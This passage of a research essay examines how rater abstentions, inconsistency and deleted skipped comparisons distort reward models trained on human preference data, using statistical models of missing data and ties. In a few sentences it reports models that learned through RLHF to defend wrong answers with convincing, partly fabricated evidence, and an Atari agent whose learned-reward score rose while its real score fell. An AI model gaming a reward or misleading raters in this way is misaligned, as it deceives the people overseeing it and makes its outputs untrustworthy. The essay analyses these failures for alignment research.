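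For 44 of the inconsistencies in PRISM, the prompt and response were identical each time. One annotator gave a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, because the content offered no plausible basis for a preference. They classed another 14 (32%) as preferences annotators had constructed on the spot. For example, an annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other.

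The 57% is a share of the cases that were already inconsistent, so it doesn't mean that most preference data consists of non-attitudes. Scores can also change because a person's idea of what deserves a 50 has changed, a problem that comparing two responses avoids. The examples do show that raters give arbitrary answers on easy material as well as hard material, since something like a greeting gives them almost nothing to prefer.

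In PluriHarms, annotators with above-average consistency rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. If non-attitudes were pure noise, removing the people who produce them would have left the average judgement about the same. Part of this effect may come from the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if even half of the effect is real, arbitrary answers bias a dataset in one direction, and collecting more of them won't cancel the error.

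A developer could not easily have screened out these annotators, because their demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in consistency, and inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

When a survey offers a "no opinion" option, many respondents choose it, including some who do have opinions. The psychologist Jon Krosnick argues that people often satisfice, doing just enough work to produce an acceptable answer, and "no opinion" takes the least work. In 2002, Krosnick and colleagues reported nine experiments from three household surveys. The option attracted people who put little effort into the survey, and it attracted more people later in the questionnaire. Leaving it out did not make the answers less reliable.

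Raters could also use a "can't tell" button on a preference task to avoid work. A mathematician who has read forty pairs of proofs that day may press it to skip a pair they could have judged. This partly justifies discouraging abstention, as Christiano and colleagues did with their Atari contractors.

Discouraging abstention does not make raters work harder, however. Skips were rare in *PhyGround*, but it still removed the ratings of 107 of its 459 annotators, most commonly for giving the same or nearly the same score to every video on every question. These annotators did not need to skip to save effort, because giving identical scores was just as easy.

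### Raters who don't know that they are guessing

Raters can abstain for lack of knowledge only if they notice the lack, and often they don't. In *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. The participants did barely better than chance, but on average they were about two-thirds sure of their answers. Like a comparison, the task had two answers and plenty of detail on which to base a hunch.

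The film plots in Totakura and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. The averages and standard deviations in the paper imply that at least one of the nine workers labelled fewer than half of the plots correctly, and that none abstained on more than about 15%. At least one worker was therefore wrong far more often than they abstained. Carelessness could explain this as well as overconfidence, but the difference doesn't matter for the training data, because neither a careless worker nor an overconfident one enters a 0.

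Incomplete reading can produce the same false confidence. The annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* often stopped early and covered on average only 55% of the words in a response. If the faulty step in a proof is in the last paragraph, a rater who stopped before it has seen two sound arguments, one better written than the other, and has no apparent reason to press "can't tell".

Experts can be overconfident as well, even after unusually careful preparation. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark kept only labels they reported strong confidence in. On the remaining 92 pairs, the estimated agreement between humans was 77%. That is fairly high for a matter of research taste, and some pairs may have no right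 answer. But where one proposal was better, an expert could be strongly confident and still choose the other.

### How a few overconfident raters affect the labels

Like reassignment, an abstention option helps only if the raters who answer know more than those who abstain. Suppose a developer sends an expertise-limited comparison to a pool with three kinds of rater. Experts usually answer and are usually right. Cautious novices rarely answer. Overconfident novices answer as often as the experts but do no better than chance.

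| Group | Share of pool | Chance of answering | Chance of being right | Share of labels collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 95% | 85% | 36% |
| Cautious novices | 50% | 10% | 55% | 10% |
| Overconfident novices | 30% | 95% | 50% | 54% |

Under forced choice everybody answers, and the share of right labels is

0.20 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 59.5%.

If raters may abstain, each group contributes only in proportion to how often it answers. The chance that a request produces a label is

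0.20 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 52.5%,

and the chance that it produces a right one is

0.19 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.285 × 0.50 = 33.2%.

Dividing the second by the first gives 63%. The developer has lost nearly half of the labels and gained less than four percentage points of accuracy. Most of the novices now abstain, but the overconfident ones still answer and supply more than half of the remaining labels.

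If the pool contained only experts and cautious novices, allowing abstention would raise the share of correct labels from 64% under forced choice to 79%. The developer might not need to remove the overconfident novices, though. If training persuaded them to answer as rarely as the cautious ones, 76% of the labels would be right. Payment schemes that penalize wrong answers more than abstentions are meant to encourage this, but they can only influence people who suspect they might be wrong.

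The low effort that Krosnick worried about can reverse the result. Suppose the overconfident novices keep answering and the experts, tired of long proofs, answer only half the time. Then 59% of the labels are right, slightly fewer than under forced choice. An abstention option makes labels worse whenever enough of the people who could have judged a comparison skip it instead.

A developer could not tell from the labels alone which of these cases applied. If 63% of the labels favour the better response, the reward model learns a reward gap of about 0.5, while the experts' judgements imply a gap of about 1.7. As with the reassigned proofs, a record of abstentions would give the developer some warning, because 47.5% of the requests for this comparison produce no answer, compared with perhaps 3% for an easy one.

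## What does deleting skipped comparisons do to the learned reward?

Most developers train the reward model only on labeled comparisons and drop the rest, so they also lose any warning they could have gotten from a record of abstentions. Whether dropping the skipped comparisons distorts the scores depends on why raters skipped, particularly on whether raters who would have chosen response A skip as often as those who would have chosen response B.

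Take one pair of responses, and imagine that every rater has an answer they would give if pressed. The odds of A among those answers define the true reward gap for the pair. Let q(A) be the response probability of raters who would choose A, and q(B) the response probability of raters who would choose B. Deleting the skips multiplies the votes for A by q(A) and the votes for B by q(B), so a reward model that fits the remaining votes learns

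learned gap = true gap + log(q(A) / q(B)).

If the two response probabilities are equal, the last term is zero, and the learned gap equals the true gap however many raters skipped. If A's supporters respond half as often as B's, the learned gap is 0.69 lower than the true gap. The true gap in this formula describes the opinion of everyone who saw the pair, which isn't always better than the opinion of those who answered. If most raters would pick a fluent but faulty proof, the true gap favours the faulty proof.

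### Kinds of missing data

Survey and medical statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades. Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) worked out when an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing, and statisticians still use the three categories that came from that work. The introductory text *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains these categories using a weighing scale as an example.

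If a scale's batteries run out and some weights go unrecorded by bad luck, those weights are missing completely at random. Comparisons are missing in the same way if a labelling website crashes and loses a tenth of them.

If a scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone recorded the surface each time, the data are "missing at random". This means that the failures can follow a pattern, but they are unrelated to the missing weights once the analyst accounts for the recorded information. Preference data are missing at random if raters skip long proofs more often than jogging tips, but their chance of skipping any given pair doesn't depend on which response they would have chosen.

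Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, as when a scale fails more often on heavy objects. In opinion research, this happens when people with weaker opinions respond less often. It also happens in preference data when raters skip comparisons because they have only a faint preference.

### Skips that depend only on the prompt and responses

Suppose 1,000 raters see a technical pair with a true reward gap of 1, so 730 would choose A and 270 B. Because the prompt is long, 80% of each group skip. Deleting the skips leaves 146 votes for A and 54 for B. A still has 73% of the votes, so the learned gap is still 1.

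The result also holds more generally. Carpenter and Smuk show in *Missing data* that dropping incomplete records leaves a regression valid if the chance of a complete record, given the predictors, does not depend on the outcome. The Bradley-Terry model is a kind of logistic regression in which the predictors are the prompt and the two responses, and the outcome is the rater's choice. So if skipping depends only on the predictors, the labelled pairs have the same preference probabilities they would have had with no skips.

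A reward model is correctly specified if some setting of its parameters reproduces the preference probability of every pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the best fit of such a model to unlimited data gives the right probability on essentially every pair that occurs in the data. Deleting skipped comparisons therefore leaves the model consistent, meaning that its error on the remaining pairs still shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate.

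In this situation, the developer loses information when the rater skips, and deleting the row afterwards loses no more. In Carpenter and Smuk's argument, a skipped comparison is missing only the rater's answer, since the prompt and responses are known. The rater would have chosen either A or B, and the probabilities of those two choices add up to 1 under any parameters, so the row gives no evidence for one setting of the parameters over another.

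Skipping still makes the learned reward less precise. With 100 labels on a pair whose true reward gap is 1, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 1.4. With 20 labels, it runs from about 0 to 2. Since most real pairs get only one label or a few, the imprecision affects how the reward model weighs features common in the skipped material, such as the steps of a formal argument.

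Pukdee and colleagues point out that a reward model orders a pair correctly as long as its error in estimating the gap between the two rewards is smaller than the gap itself. Having fewer labels is therefore most likely to put close responses in the wrong order, where a mistake matters least. An expertise-limited pair with a gap of 3 can still be ordered correctly despite a large error, provided that someone qualified has labelled enough similar pairs.

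Deleting skipped comparisons can leave some kinds of pairs with no labels at all. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026), which ranks language models by people's votes, assumes that votes are missing at random and that every pair has some chance of getting one. Statisticians call the second assumption positivity. It fails if raters label pairs of school-level proofs but skip every pair of research-level proofs. The reward model will still score research-level proofs, but it has to extrapolate from school-level ones, and the data contain no labels for checking whether the extrapolation is right.

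Deleting skipped comparisons can also leave no labelled pairs connecting two groups of responses. Suppose raters label pairs of short answers and pairs of long answers, but skip every pair that mixes the two. Adding 5 points to the score of every long answer would leave the predicted probabilities for all labelled pairs unchanged, so the labels can't determine whether long answers are better than short ones. The trained model will still favour one or the other, for reasons unrelated to what raters think of length.

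Pukdee and colleagues measure this weakness with a quantity they call connectivity. It is low when two reward models could disagree widely about the responses of interest and still nearly agree on every pair in the data. They trained the same simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested it on general-purpose instructions. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data had a connectivity of 0.00033 to the test material and gave 74.0% accuracy. SHP had a connectivity of 0.00151 and gave 78.4%, even though its learned gaps were smaller. But a safety dataset with a connectivity of only 0.000085 gave 74.8%. The datasets also differ in their prompts and raters, so the comparison is only loose evidence about coverage.

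### When the model cannot fit every pair

The guarantee of consistency applies only to a correctly specified model. Pukdee and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, the Bradley-Terry loss is an average of the mismatch between the true and predicted preference probabilities on each pair, weighted by how often the pair occurs in the labelled data. If a model can reduce every mismatch to zero, it will do so whatever the weights are. Otherwise, it must trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and it fits the frequently labelled pairs best. Skipping changes the weights, so it changes the fit of such a model even when skips are unrelated to the answers people would have given.

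*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example of how far this can go. The paper studies Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the same arithmetic applies to a reward model. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The model has a single adjustable number, w, and must give the responses scores of w, −w and 0.

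| Share of comparisons that raters label | Best-fitting w | Learned scores (true rewards 2, 3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | −0.43 | −0.43, 0.43, 0 |
| All between the first and third responses, but one in five that involve the best response | 0.13 | 0.13, −0.13, 0 |

The best response gets the highest score when the labels are complete, but the lowest when raters skip most of the comparisons that involve it. This happens even though each remaining label follows the true preferences, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not fix this.

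Even a large neural network can be misspecified as a reward model if its raters have different preferences, though it can represent far more patterns of reward than a one-parameter model, which no developer would use. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that when several groups each follow their own Bradley-Terry model, a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general describe their combined votes.

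In one example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups rate three responses. One group gives them rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other gives 3, 9 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, training favours the second response over the first. At 4%, it favours the first, and the reversal remains even with unlimited data. The example is finely balanced, since the population splits almost evenly between the first two responses. But they also found a reversal using rewards estimated from a survey of 5,101 people about electric cars, where moderately changing how often each option was sampled changed which one ranked first. Skipping can change sampling shares in the same way if raters avoid some responses more than others.

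More data does little to correct for a misspecified preference model. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 cut the average error in predicted preference probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley-Terry model was correct. When the model was misspecified, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points.

### Skips that depend on how close the responses seem

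Many raters skip a comparison because neither response seems clearly better. How close the responses seem also affects which one a rater would have chosen, so these skips are usually missing not at random. Two old statistical models of ties can describe these skips if the tie outcome is treated as a skip.

Write a and b for the exponentials of the two rewards, so that the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability of choosing A is a/(a + b). Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, changes the probabilities to

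P(A) = a / (a + tb) and P(B) = b / (ta + b),

and the rater is otherwise undecided. Each rater perceives the true gap plus some random error. A rater chooses A if the perceived gap is above log t, chooses B if it is below −log t, and can't decide if it lies in between. The number t, which is at least 1, therefore sets the width of the undecided zone. At t = 1 the zone disappears and the ordinary model returns.

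Suppose the true gap is 1 and t is 2. The values in this section are illustrations, not measurements. Then 57.6% of raters choose A, 15.5% choose B, and 26.9% are undecided. After the developer deletes the undecided cases, the odds of A are 57.6 to 15.5, which gives a learned gap of 1.31.

Deleting the undecided raters' comparisons widens the gap because these raters are more evenly divided than the others. If they followed their slight leanings, only 58% of them would choose A, compared with 73% of all raters. Among raters who lean towards A, 79% return a judgement, compared with 58% of those who lean towards B. The natural logarithm of the ratio between these two rates is 0.31, which is how much the gap grows.

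If the same raters were forced to choose, the learned gap would depend on how the undecided ones did it. If they followed their leanings, the gap would be exactly 1. If they flipped a coin, it would be 0.90, by a formula that *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) derives from the Rao-Kupper model. Deletion therefore exaggerates gaps, by up to 0.69 when t is 2, while random guessing shrinks them, by at most 0.22 at the same t.

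Davidson's model, from 1970, leads to a different conclusion. It gives the outcomes A, B and undecided the weights

a, b and v√(ab),

and the probability of each outcome is its weight divided by the sum of all three. A larger v means more undecided raters. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, note that the odds between A and B among the decided raters are then a to b, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. With a true gap of 1 and v = 1, 31% of raters are undecided, and the learned gap after deletion is still 1.00.

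| True gap | Undecided, Rao-Kupper (t = 2) | Learned gap | Undecided, Davidson (v = 1) | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 33% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 33% | 0.40 | 33% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.31 | 31% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.62 | 18% | 3.00 |

Under Davidson's model, undecided raters who had to choose would split between A and B in the same proportion as everyone else. This follows from the psychologist Duncan Luce's principle that removing one option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. Under Rao and Kupper's model, the undecided raters would split more evenly.

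The decisive choices can't show whether Rao and Kupper's model or Davidson's is right. If 79% of the decisive labels on a pair favour A, the true reward gap could be 1 under Rao and Kupper's model with t at 2, or 1.31 under Davidson's with any value of v. It is also hard to choose between the models by their past success, since Rao and Kupper and Davidson illustrated them with data from the same experiment (Agresti, 1992).

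In theory, comparing several pairs helps a little in detecting the effect of deletion. Suppose A beats B by a true gap of 1, and B beats C by 1. Under Rao and Kupper's model with t at 2, deletion turns each of those gaps into 1.31, but it turns the gap of 2 between A and C into 2.52, which is less than the sum of 2.62. No set of scores fits all three gaps exactly, so deletion makes the Bradley-Terry model slightly misspecified. But the discrepancy is small: 92.5% of the remaining labels favour A over C, while a gap of 2.62 would give 93.2%. Detecting this difference would take more than 10,000 labels on that pair, and differences between raters could produce a discrepancy of the same size.

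A count of the skips would be more informative, because at a gap of 3 the undecided share is 7% under one model and 18% under the other. But this test relies on t or v being the same for every pair, and the evidence is against that. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both models to votes from Chatbot Arena. With one parameter for all ties, the errors on tie outcomes exceeded 10%. Letting the parameter vary between pairs of chatbots cut those errors by two orders of magnitude. Arena's ties aren't abstentions, but there is no obvious reason for the abstention zone to be more uniform.

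Under Rao and Kupper's model, deleting skipped comparisons can at most double a reward gap, so if t can vary freely, a learned gap of 1.31 is consistent with any true gap from 0.66 to 1.31. Within a single pair, deletion never changes which response has the higher reward. It causes problems when the reward model combines pairs with different values of t.

Suppose two prompts each have a true gap of 1 between their responses. On the casual prompt, t is 1.2 and 7% of raters are undecided. On the technical prompt, t is 5 and 58% are undecided. Deleting the undecided comparisons gives a learned gap of 1.08 on the casual prompt and 1.64 on the technical one. The reward model learns a stronger preference on the technical prompt, where raters found it harder to decide.

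In the next stage of training, if the penalty for drifting from the starting model has a weight of 1, optimal training multiplies the language model's odds of writing A instead of B by the exponential of the reward gap. The multiplier should be 2.7 on both prompts, but the learned gaps make it 3.0 on the casual prompt and 5.1 on the technical one, where the judgements were least secure.

If t also varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt, the reward model can rank the responses in the wrong order. Suppose raters compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B. A's true reward is 1.2 higher than C's, and the pair is easy to judge, with t at 1.2. B's true reward is only 1 higher than C's, but B is hard to check, and t is 5. The reward model learns a gap of 1.30 between A and C and 1.64 between B and C, so it ranks B above A. This could easily happen in practice, since most responses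 appear in only one or a few comparisons.

Xing (2026) similarly concludes in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that a Bradley-Terry model can recover a misleading ranking when raters answer but have limited, uneven attention. Inattention makes a large gap look small, while deleting skips adds the opposite distortion by making the gap among the remaining labels look larger.

### Skips that depend on the unseen answer

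Raters on one side of a question may also skip more often than raters on the other, for reasons unrelated to how close the responses seem. Suppose a careful answer explains its uncertainty, and a confident answer to the same prompt does not. Of 100 raters, 60 would prefer the careful answer, but half of these skip because they like to check claims before judging them and run out of time. Only 10% of the other 40 skip.

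| | Would prefer the careful answer | Would prefer the confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 60 | 40 |
| Skips | 30 | 4 |
| Labels | 30 | 36 |

Only 45% of the labels favour the careful answer. Its true reward is 0.41 higher than the other answer's, but its learned reward is 0.18 lower.

Small majorities are the easiest to reverse. At the same skip rates, the learned gap falls by 0.59 whatever the size of the majority. That drop reverses a 60% majority but only shrinks a 95% majority to 91%. In the example, the order reverses once more than 40% of the raters who prefer the careful answer skip.

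Similar losses occur when developers infer preferences from behaviour. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats copying a response as feedback, and separates whether a user likes the response from whether they give any feedback. A user who likes a response but doesn't copy it leaves the same record as one who dislikes it.

A reward model scores features, so a distortion on one pair spreads to other pairs. Carpenter and Smuk explain which estimates in a logistic regression are biased when records are missing. If the chance that a record is missing depends only on the outcome, only the constant is biased. In preference data, the constant would represent a habit of favouring whichever response comes first on the screen. If the chance depends on both the outcome and one predictor, that predictor's coefficient is also biased, but the other coefficients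 are not.

If raters skip in the same way on every pair that sets a careful answer against a confident one, the reward model's weight for carefulness falls from 0.41 to −0.18, while its weights for features such as clarity stay correct. The error would be hard to notice because the reward model would still perform well on most comparisons. But it would penalise careful answers to new prompts, and the next stage of training would make the language model write fewer of them.

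Skips that depend on the unseen answer can also improve the learned reward. In the earlier example of reassigned proofs, the mathematicians always answer, while the lay raters, who tend to pick the faulty proof, usually skip. If everyone had to answer, 36.5% of the labels would favour the sound proof, compared with 53% when the skips are deleted. The remaining labels are therefore a better guide to which proof is sound, even though they are a biased sample of what all the raters think.

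If the developer had recorded which raters were mathematicians, the same data would be missing at random, because within each group of raters skipping is unrelated to the answer. The developer could then estimate what each group prefers and rely on the mathematicians' preferences. But according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain only prompts, responses and a label for the preferred response, and detailed logs of which tasks went to whom are often missing. An analyst can't tell from such a dataset whether skipping depended on expertise.

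Carpenter and Smuk stress that no one can tell for certain from a dataset whether values are missing at random or not at random, because the difference depends on the missing values themselves. In the example of the careful answer, a developer who kept a full record would see 30 labels for the careful answer, 36 for the confident one and 34 skips. If skipping were unrelated to preference, the best estimate would be that 45% of raters prefer the careful answer. But the true share could be as low as 30%, if everyone who skipped preferred the confident answer, or as high as 64%, if they all preferred the careful one. Any correction has to narrow that range with an assumption about the raters who skipped or with new information from them.

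## Do reward models get worse in practice when hard comparisons are missing?

In theory, deleting skipped comparisons can badly distort a reward model. The practical effect depends on how reward models score the kinds of responses that raters skip comparing, and the evidence on that is mostly indirect.

If lay raters label thousands of everyday answers but skip research-level proofs, the reward model may score proofs on style. Among everyday answers, the fluent, well-organised and confident ones are usually better, so the model learns to reward those features. It would then reward them in proofs too, where a fluent answer may be wrong and there are no labels to correct the score. Reinforcement learning would then push the language model towards proofs that sound right.

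### Cues that ordinary raters can see

Reward models learn cues such as structure and verbosity. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and automated judges favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. Across all the biases it examined, the models' preferences differed from those of the majority of human raters in 39.4% of evaluations, so they don't just reflect people's taste for such features.

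Training against the reward model's score makes this worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the data. It also cites a study in which models learned through RLHF to defend wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated. Human approval rose, but correctness barely changed. Because people did judge those answers, the study is better evidence about confident errors than about missing labels.

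An older experiment, reported in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), is closer to the case of missing labels. Researchers froze a reward model trained to score Atari games, then trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score fell sharply. The paper argues that a reward model has to be accurate even in situations the agent has never visited. Those situations had no labels because nobody had seen them, but a reward model also lacks labels for responses that raters saw and skipped.

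### Tests on hard comparisons

Several recent papers report that reward models fail on "hard" comparisons, but "hard" often doesn't mean that judging them takes expertise. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a widely used test that includes versions of each correct and incorrect answer with different lengths and formatting. The test's Hard split contains the pairs in which the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one.

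According to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models are close to random on that split. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that some reward models score above 90% on easy pairs and below 50% on hard ones. Scores below 50% are worse than chance, which suggests that something in the wrong answers leads these models to score them higher. But a rater with ordinary knowledge might judge many RM-Bench pairs easily, so although these results show that reward models rely on visible cues, they don't show that missing expert labels are the cause.

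Law is a better test of expertise. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose language model, did best, picking the better answer 86.9% of the time. Of the six conventional reward models, which output a single score, the best was right 78.1% of the time and the others between 63% and 71%. Huang and colleagues suggest that good legal preference data is scarce and that general preferences hardly transfer to law.

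Their own results give reasons to doubt this explanation. The reward model that scored 78.1% is based on Qwen3-8B, a small language model that scored 75.7% when prompted to judge. A reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B scored 71.4%, while Llama 3.2 3B itself scored 56.2% when prompted. So reward training seems to have helped these small models in law, and much of the gap between them and Claude is probably due to size. Huang and colleagues also found that training on legal preferences brought limited and inconsistent gains, which would be surprising if missing legal labels were the main problem. Showing five of the judges a reference answer raised their accuracy by 3 to 8 percentage points, so some of their errors came from not knowing the correct answer.

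*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) also found that training two models on general comparisons improved their legal judgements, even without legal preference data. The comparisons covered whether responses were faithful to supplied documents and declined to answer when they should. Adding legal preferences did not consistently help further.

Neither result establishes what happens on comparisons that raters avoid. Huang and colleagues kept a pair only if a human annotator confirmed the automatic verdict and the automatic scores differed by at least 10%, so the benchmark excludes close or disputed pairs.

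### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Missing labels on hard comparisons would matter little if reward models generalised well from easy ones. The most encouraging result comes from *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which trained reward models only on levels 1 to 3 of a set of competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The reward models learned to judge whether each step of a solution, or its final answer, was correct.

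The researchers then had a language model generate many solutions to each test problem and took a vote among the answers, weighting each solution by its reward model score. The weighted vote beat an unweighted majority vote, and the improvement was especially clear at levels 4 and 5. Reinforcement learning with human supervision on only the easy problems could outperform training on final answers at every level.

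However, the labels in this study recorded correctness, so training on them did little to teach the reward model to score responses by style. The hard problems were also of the same kind as the easy ones. Learning to check level 3 algebra helps a reward model judge level 5 problems, but training on preferences between jogging tips would help little with judging a proof about uniform continuity.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) is also encouraging, although it trained language models to answer questions rather than compare answers. Training on easy data recovered 70–100% of the improvement that hard data gave on hard questions. When the labels on hard data were noisier or more expensive, easy data could be the better choice. That is an argument for letting raters skip hard comparisons when they would otherwise guess. But easy data may help less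 when the test questions are much harder than the training ones, and the researchers could test only fields where people had labelled the hard questions reliably.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer using a finer measure of difficulty. They sorted the questions in six datasets into ten difficulty levels, based on the results of thousands of language models, and trained models on one level at a time. Models improved most on neighbouring levels. On more distant levels the gains shrank, and some models did worse than before training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) likewise found that models trained with reinforcement learning on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones.

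These two studies also tested models that write answers, and judging an answer is often easier than writing one. Kordi and colleagues also found, perhaps more importantly here, that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little correlation with difficulty for language models. Raters could therefore skip comparisons that are easy for a reward model and confidently answer ones that are hard for it.

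Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models directly in *Generalization Analogies*, using 69 pairs of training and test sets. Some of the results look reassuring. A reward model trained on easy visual puzzles was right on 75% of much harder ones. Another, trained to evaluate Python programming, was right on 84% of questions about American history.

Closer tests showed that the models often favoured responses that resembled ordinary internet text, whether or not they followed the instructions. For example, some prompts asked for an answer that was not in capital letters but mentioned a $100 reward for using them. The reward models often preferred the answer in capitals. On 6 of the 15 hardest tests, even the methods that improved on standard training scored at about chance or below. Clymer and colleagues attribute the good results partly to a preference for predictable text. The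 faulty proof might easily satisfy that preference, since it looks so much like the sound one.

### A teacher who skips bad pairs

In one well-known experiment, removing comparisons helped. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, trained simulated robots using a simulated teacher who knew the true reward of every clip. The teacher could follow these rules:

1. If the total reward of both clips is below a threshold, skip the comparison and discard it.
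2. If the two totals differ by less than a second threshold, record a 50/50 label.
3. Otherwise, choose the clip with the higher total.

The "Oracle" teacher used only the third rule and so always gave a perfect label. The "Skip" teacher added the first rule, and the "Equal" teacher added the second. On one of the harder tasks, in which a four-legged robot had to walk, the robot learned better from Skip and Equal than from Oracle.

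Skip leaves out comparisons in which both clips are bad. These are not hard in either sense used so far, so the results don't show that developers can safely delete hard comparisons. If the threshold is 10, the teacher skips two clips with totals of 1 and 9, although one is clearly better, and answers when the totals are 11 and 11.1. The discussion of the results describes the skipped clips as similar, and two failures often will be, but the rule checks only that both are bad. The teacher also knew both totals exactly, so it didn't lack expertise. Skip is most like a rater who declines because both responses are poor.

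Its skips also depend only on the clips, and skipping of that kind leaves a correctly specified reward model unbiased. A robot may learn little about walking well from comparisons between two failures, though Lee and colleagues did not test that explanation. They found that robots often learned poorly from teachers who sometimes chose the wrong clip, which supports the view that a wrong label does more damage than a missing one.

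### Should developers keep hard pairs or remove them?

Researchers who deliberately select training data have reached opposite conclusions about hard pairs. Most of them use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Each response's implied reward is based on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was.

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) found that the hardest pairs were the most useful to label. They sampled eight responses per prompt and, from the 28 possible pairs, selected the one with the smallest implied reward gap. Models trained on these pairs did best, followed by models trained on random pairs and then those trained on the largest-gap pairs. Over three rounds of training, models trained on the smallest-gap pairs kept improving, while those trained on random pairs eventually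 got worse.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that removing hard pairs helped. To identify hard pairs, they trained several models on halves of a dataset and measured each model's loss on the half it had not seen. When they left out the half of UltraFeedback with the highest loss, one 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.5% to 28.9%. They argue that the hardest pairs exceed a model's capacity. Results on another dataset support this, since the best share of pairs to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

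The two studies measured difficulty differently. Yang and colleagues measured the gap before anyone had labelled the pair, so a hard pair was one where the model didn't clearly favour either response. Gao and colleagues used the loss, which depends on the recorded label and is highest when the model scores the recorded winner far below the other response. Their filtering therefore first removes pairs whose label contradicts a confident prediction, and those labels will include both valuable corrections and errors.

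Label quality also differed. Yang and colleagues treated a fixed reward model's judgments as the truth and used it both to label the pairs and to evaluate the results, so every label was correct by definition. They also used GPT-4 as a second evaluator. They acknowledge that they ignored how hard each pair would be for human annotators. UltraFeedback's labels come from language models' ratings, and some are known to be wrong.

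Gao and colleagues tried to rule out labelling errors by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in the other dataset, which did not help. That makes it unlikely that most of those labels were backwards, but many could have been arbitrary, because reversing random labels leaves them random.

The value of a hard pair depends heavily on whether its label is right. When a reward model scores two responses equally, each label pushes the gap towards the recorded winner with a strength of 0.5, compared with 0.05 when the model already scores the winner 3 points higher. If the labels for these equally scored pairs are always right, the average push towards the better response is also 0.5. If a rater is right only 57% of the time, like the lay rater on the pair of proofs, most of the pushes cancel and the average falls to 0.07. It therefore makes more sense to have small-gap pairs labelled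 by experts than by raters who would be guessing.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, also took the label into account when ranking comparisons by difficulty. Like Gao and colleagues, they therefore ranked comparisons with contradicted labels among the hardest, but they kept the hardest 10% and discarded the rest. Their study is especially relevant here because they also trained ordinary reward models.

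On RewardBench, a general test, these reward models scored higher overall than models trained on a random 10% of the data for all four datasets. They also came within about two percentage points of models trained on the full data, or did slightly better. On reasoning, though, they did worse than the full-data models for every dataset, and worse than the random 10% models for three of the four. With the Skywork dataset, reasoning accuracy was 61% after selection and 84% with all the data. A reward model can evidently lose much of its ability in one area while its overall score hardly changes.

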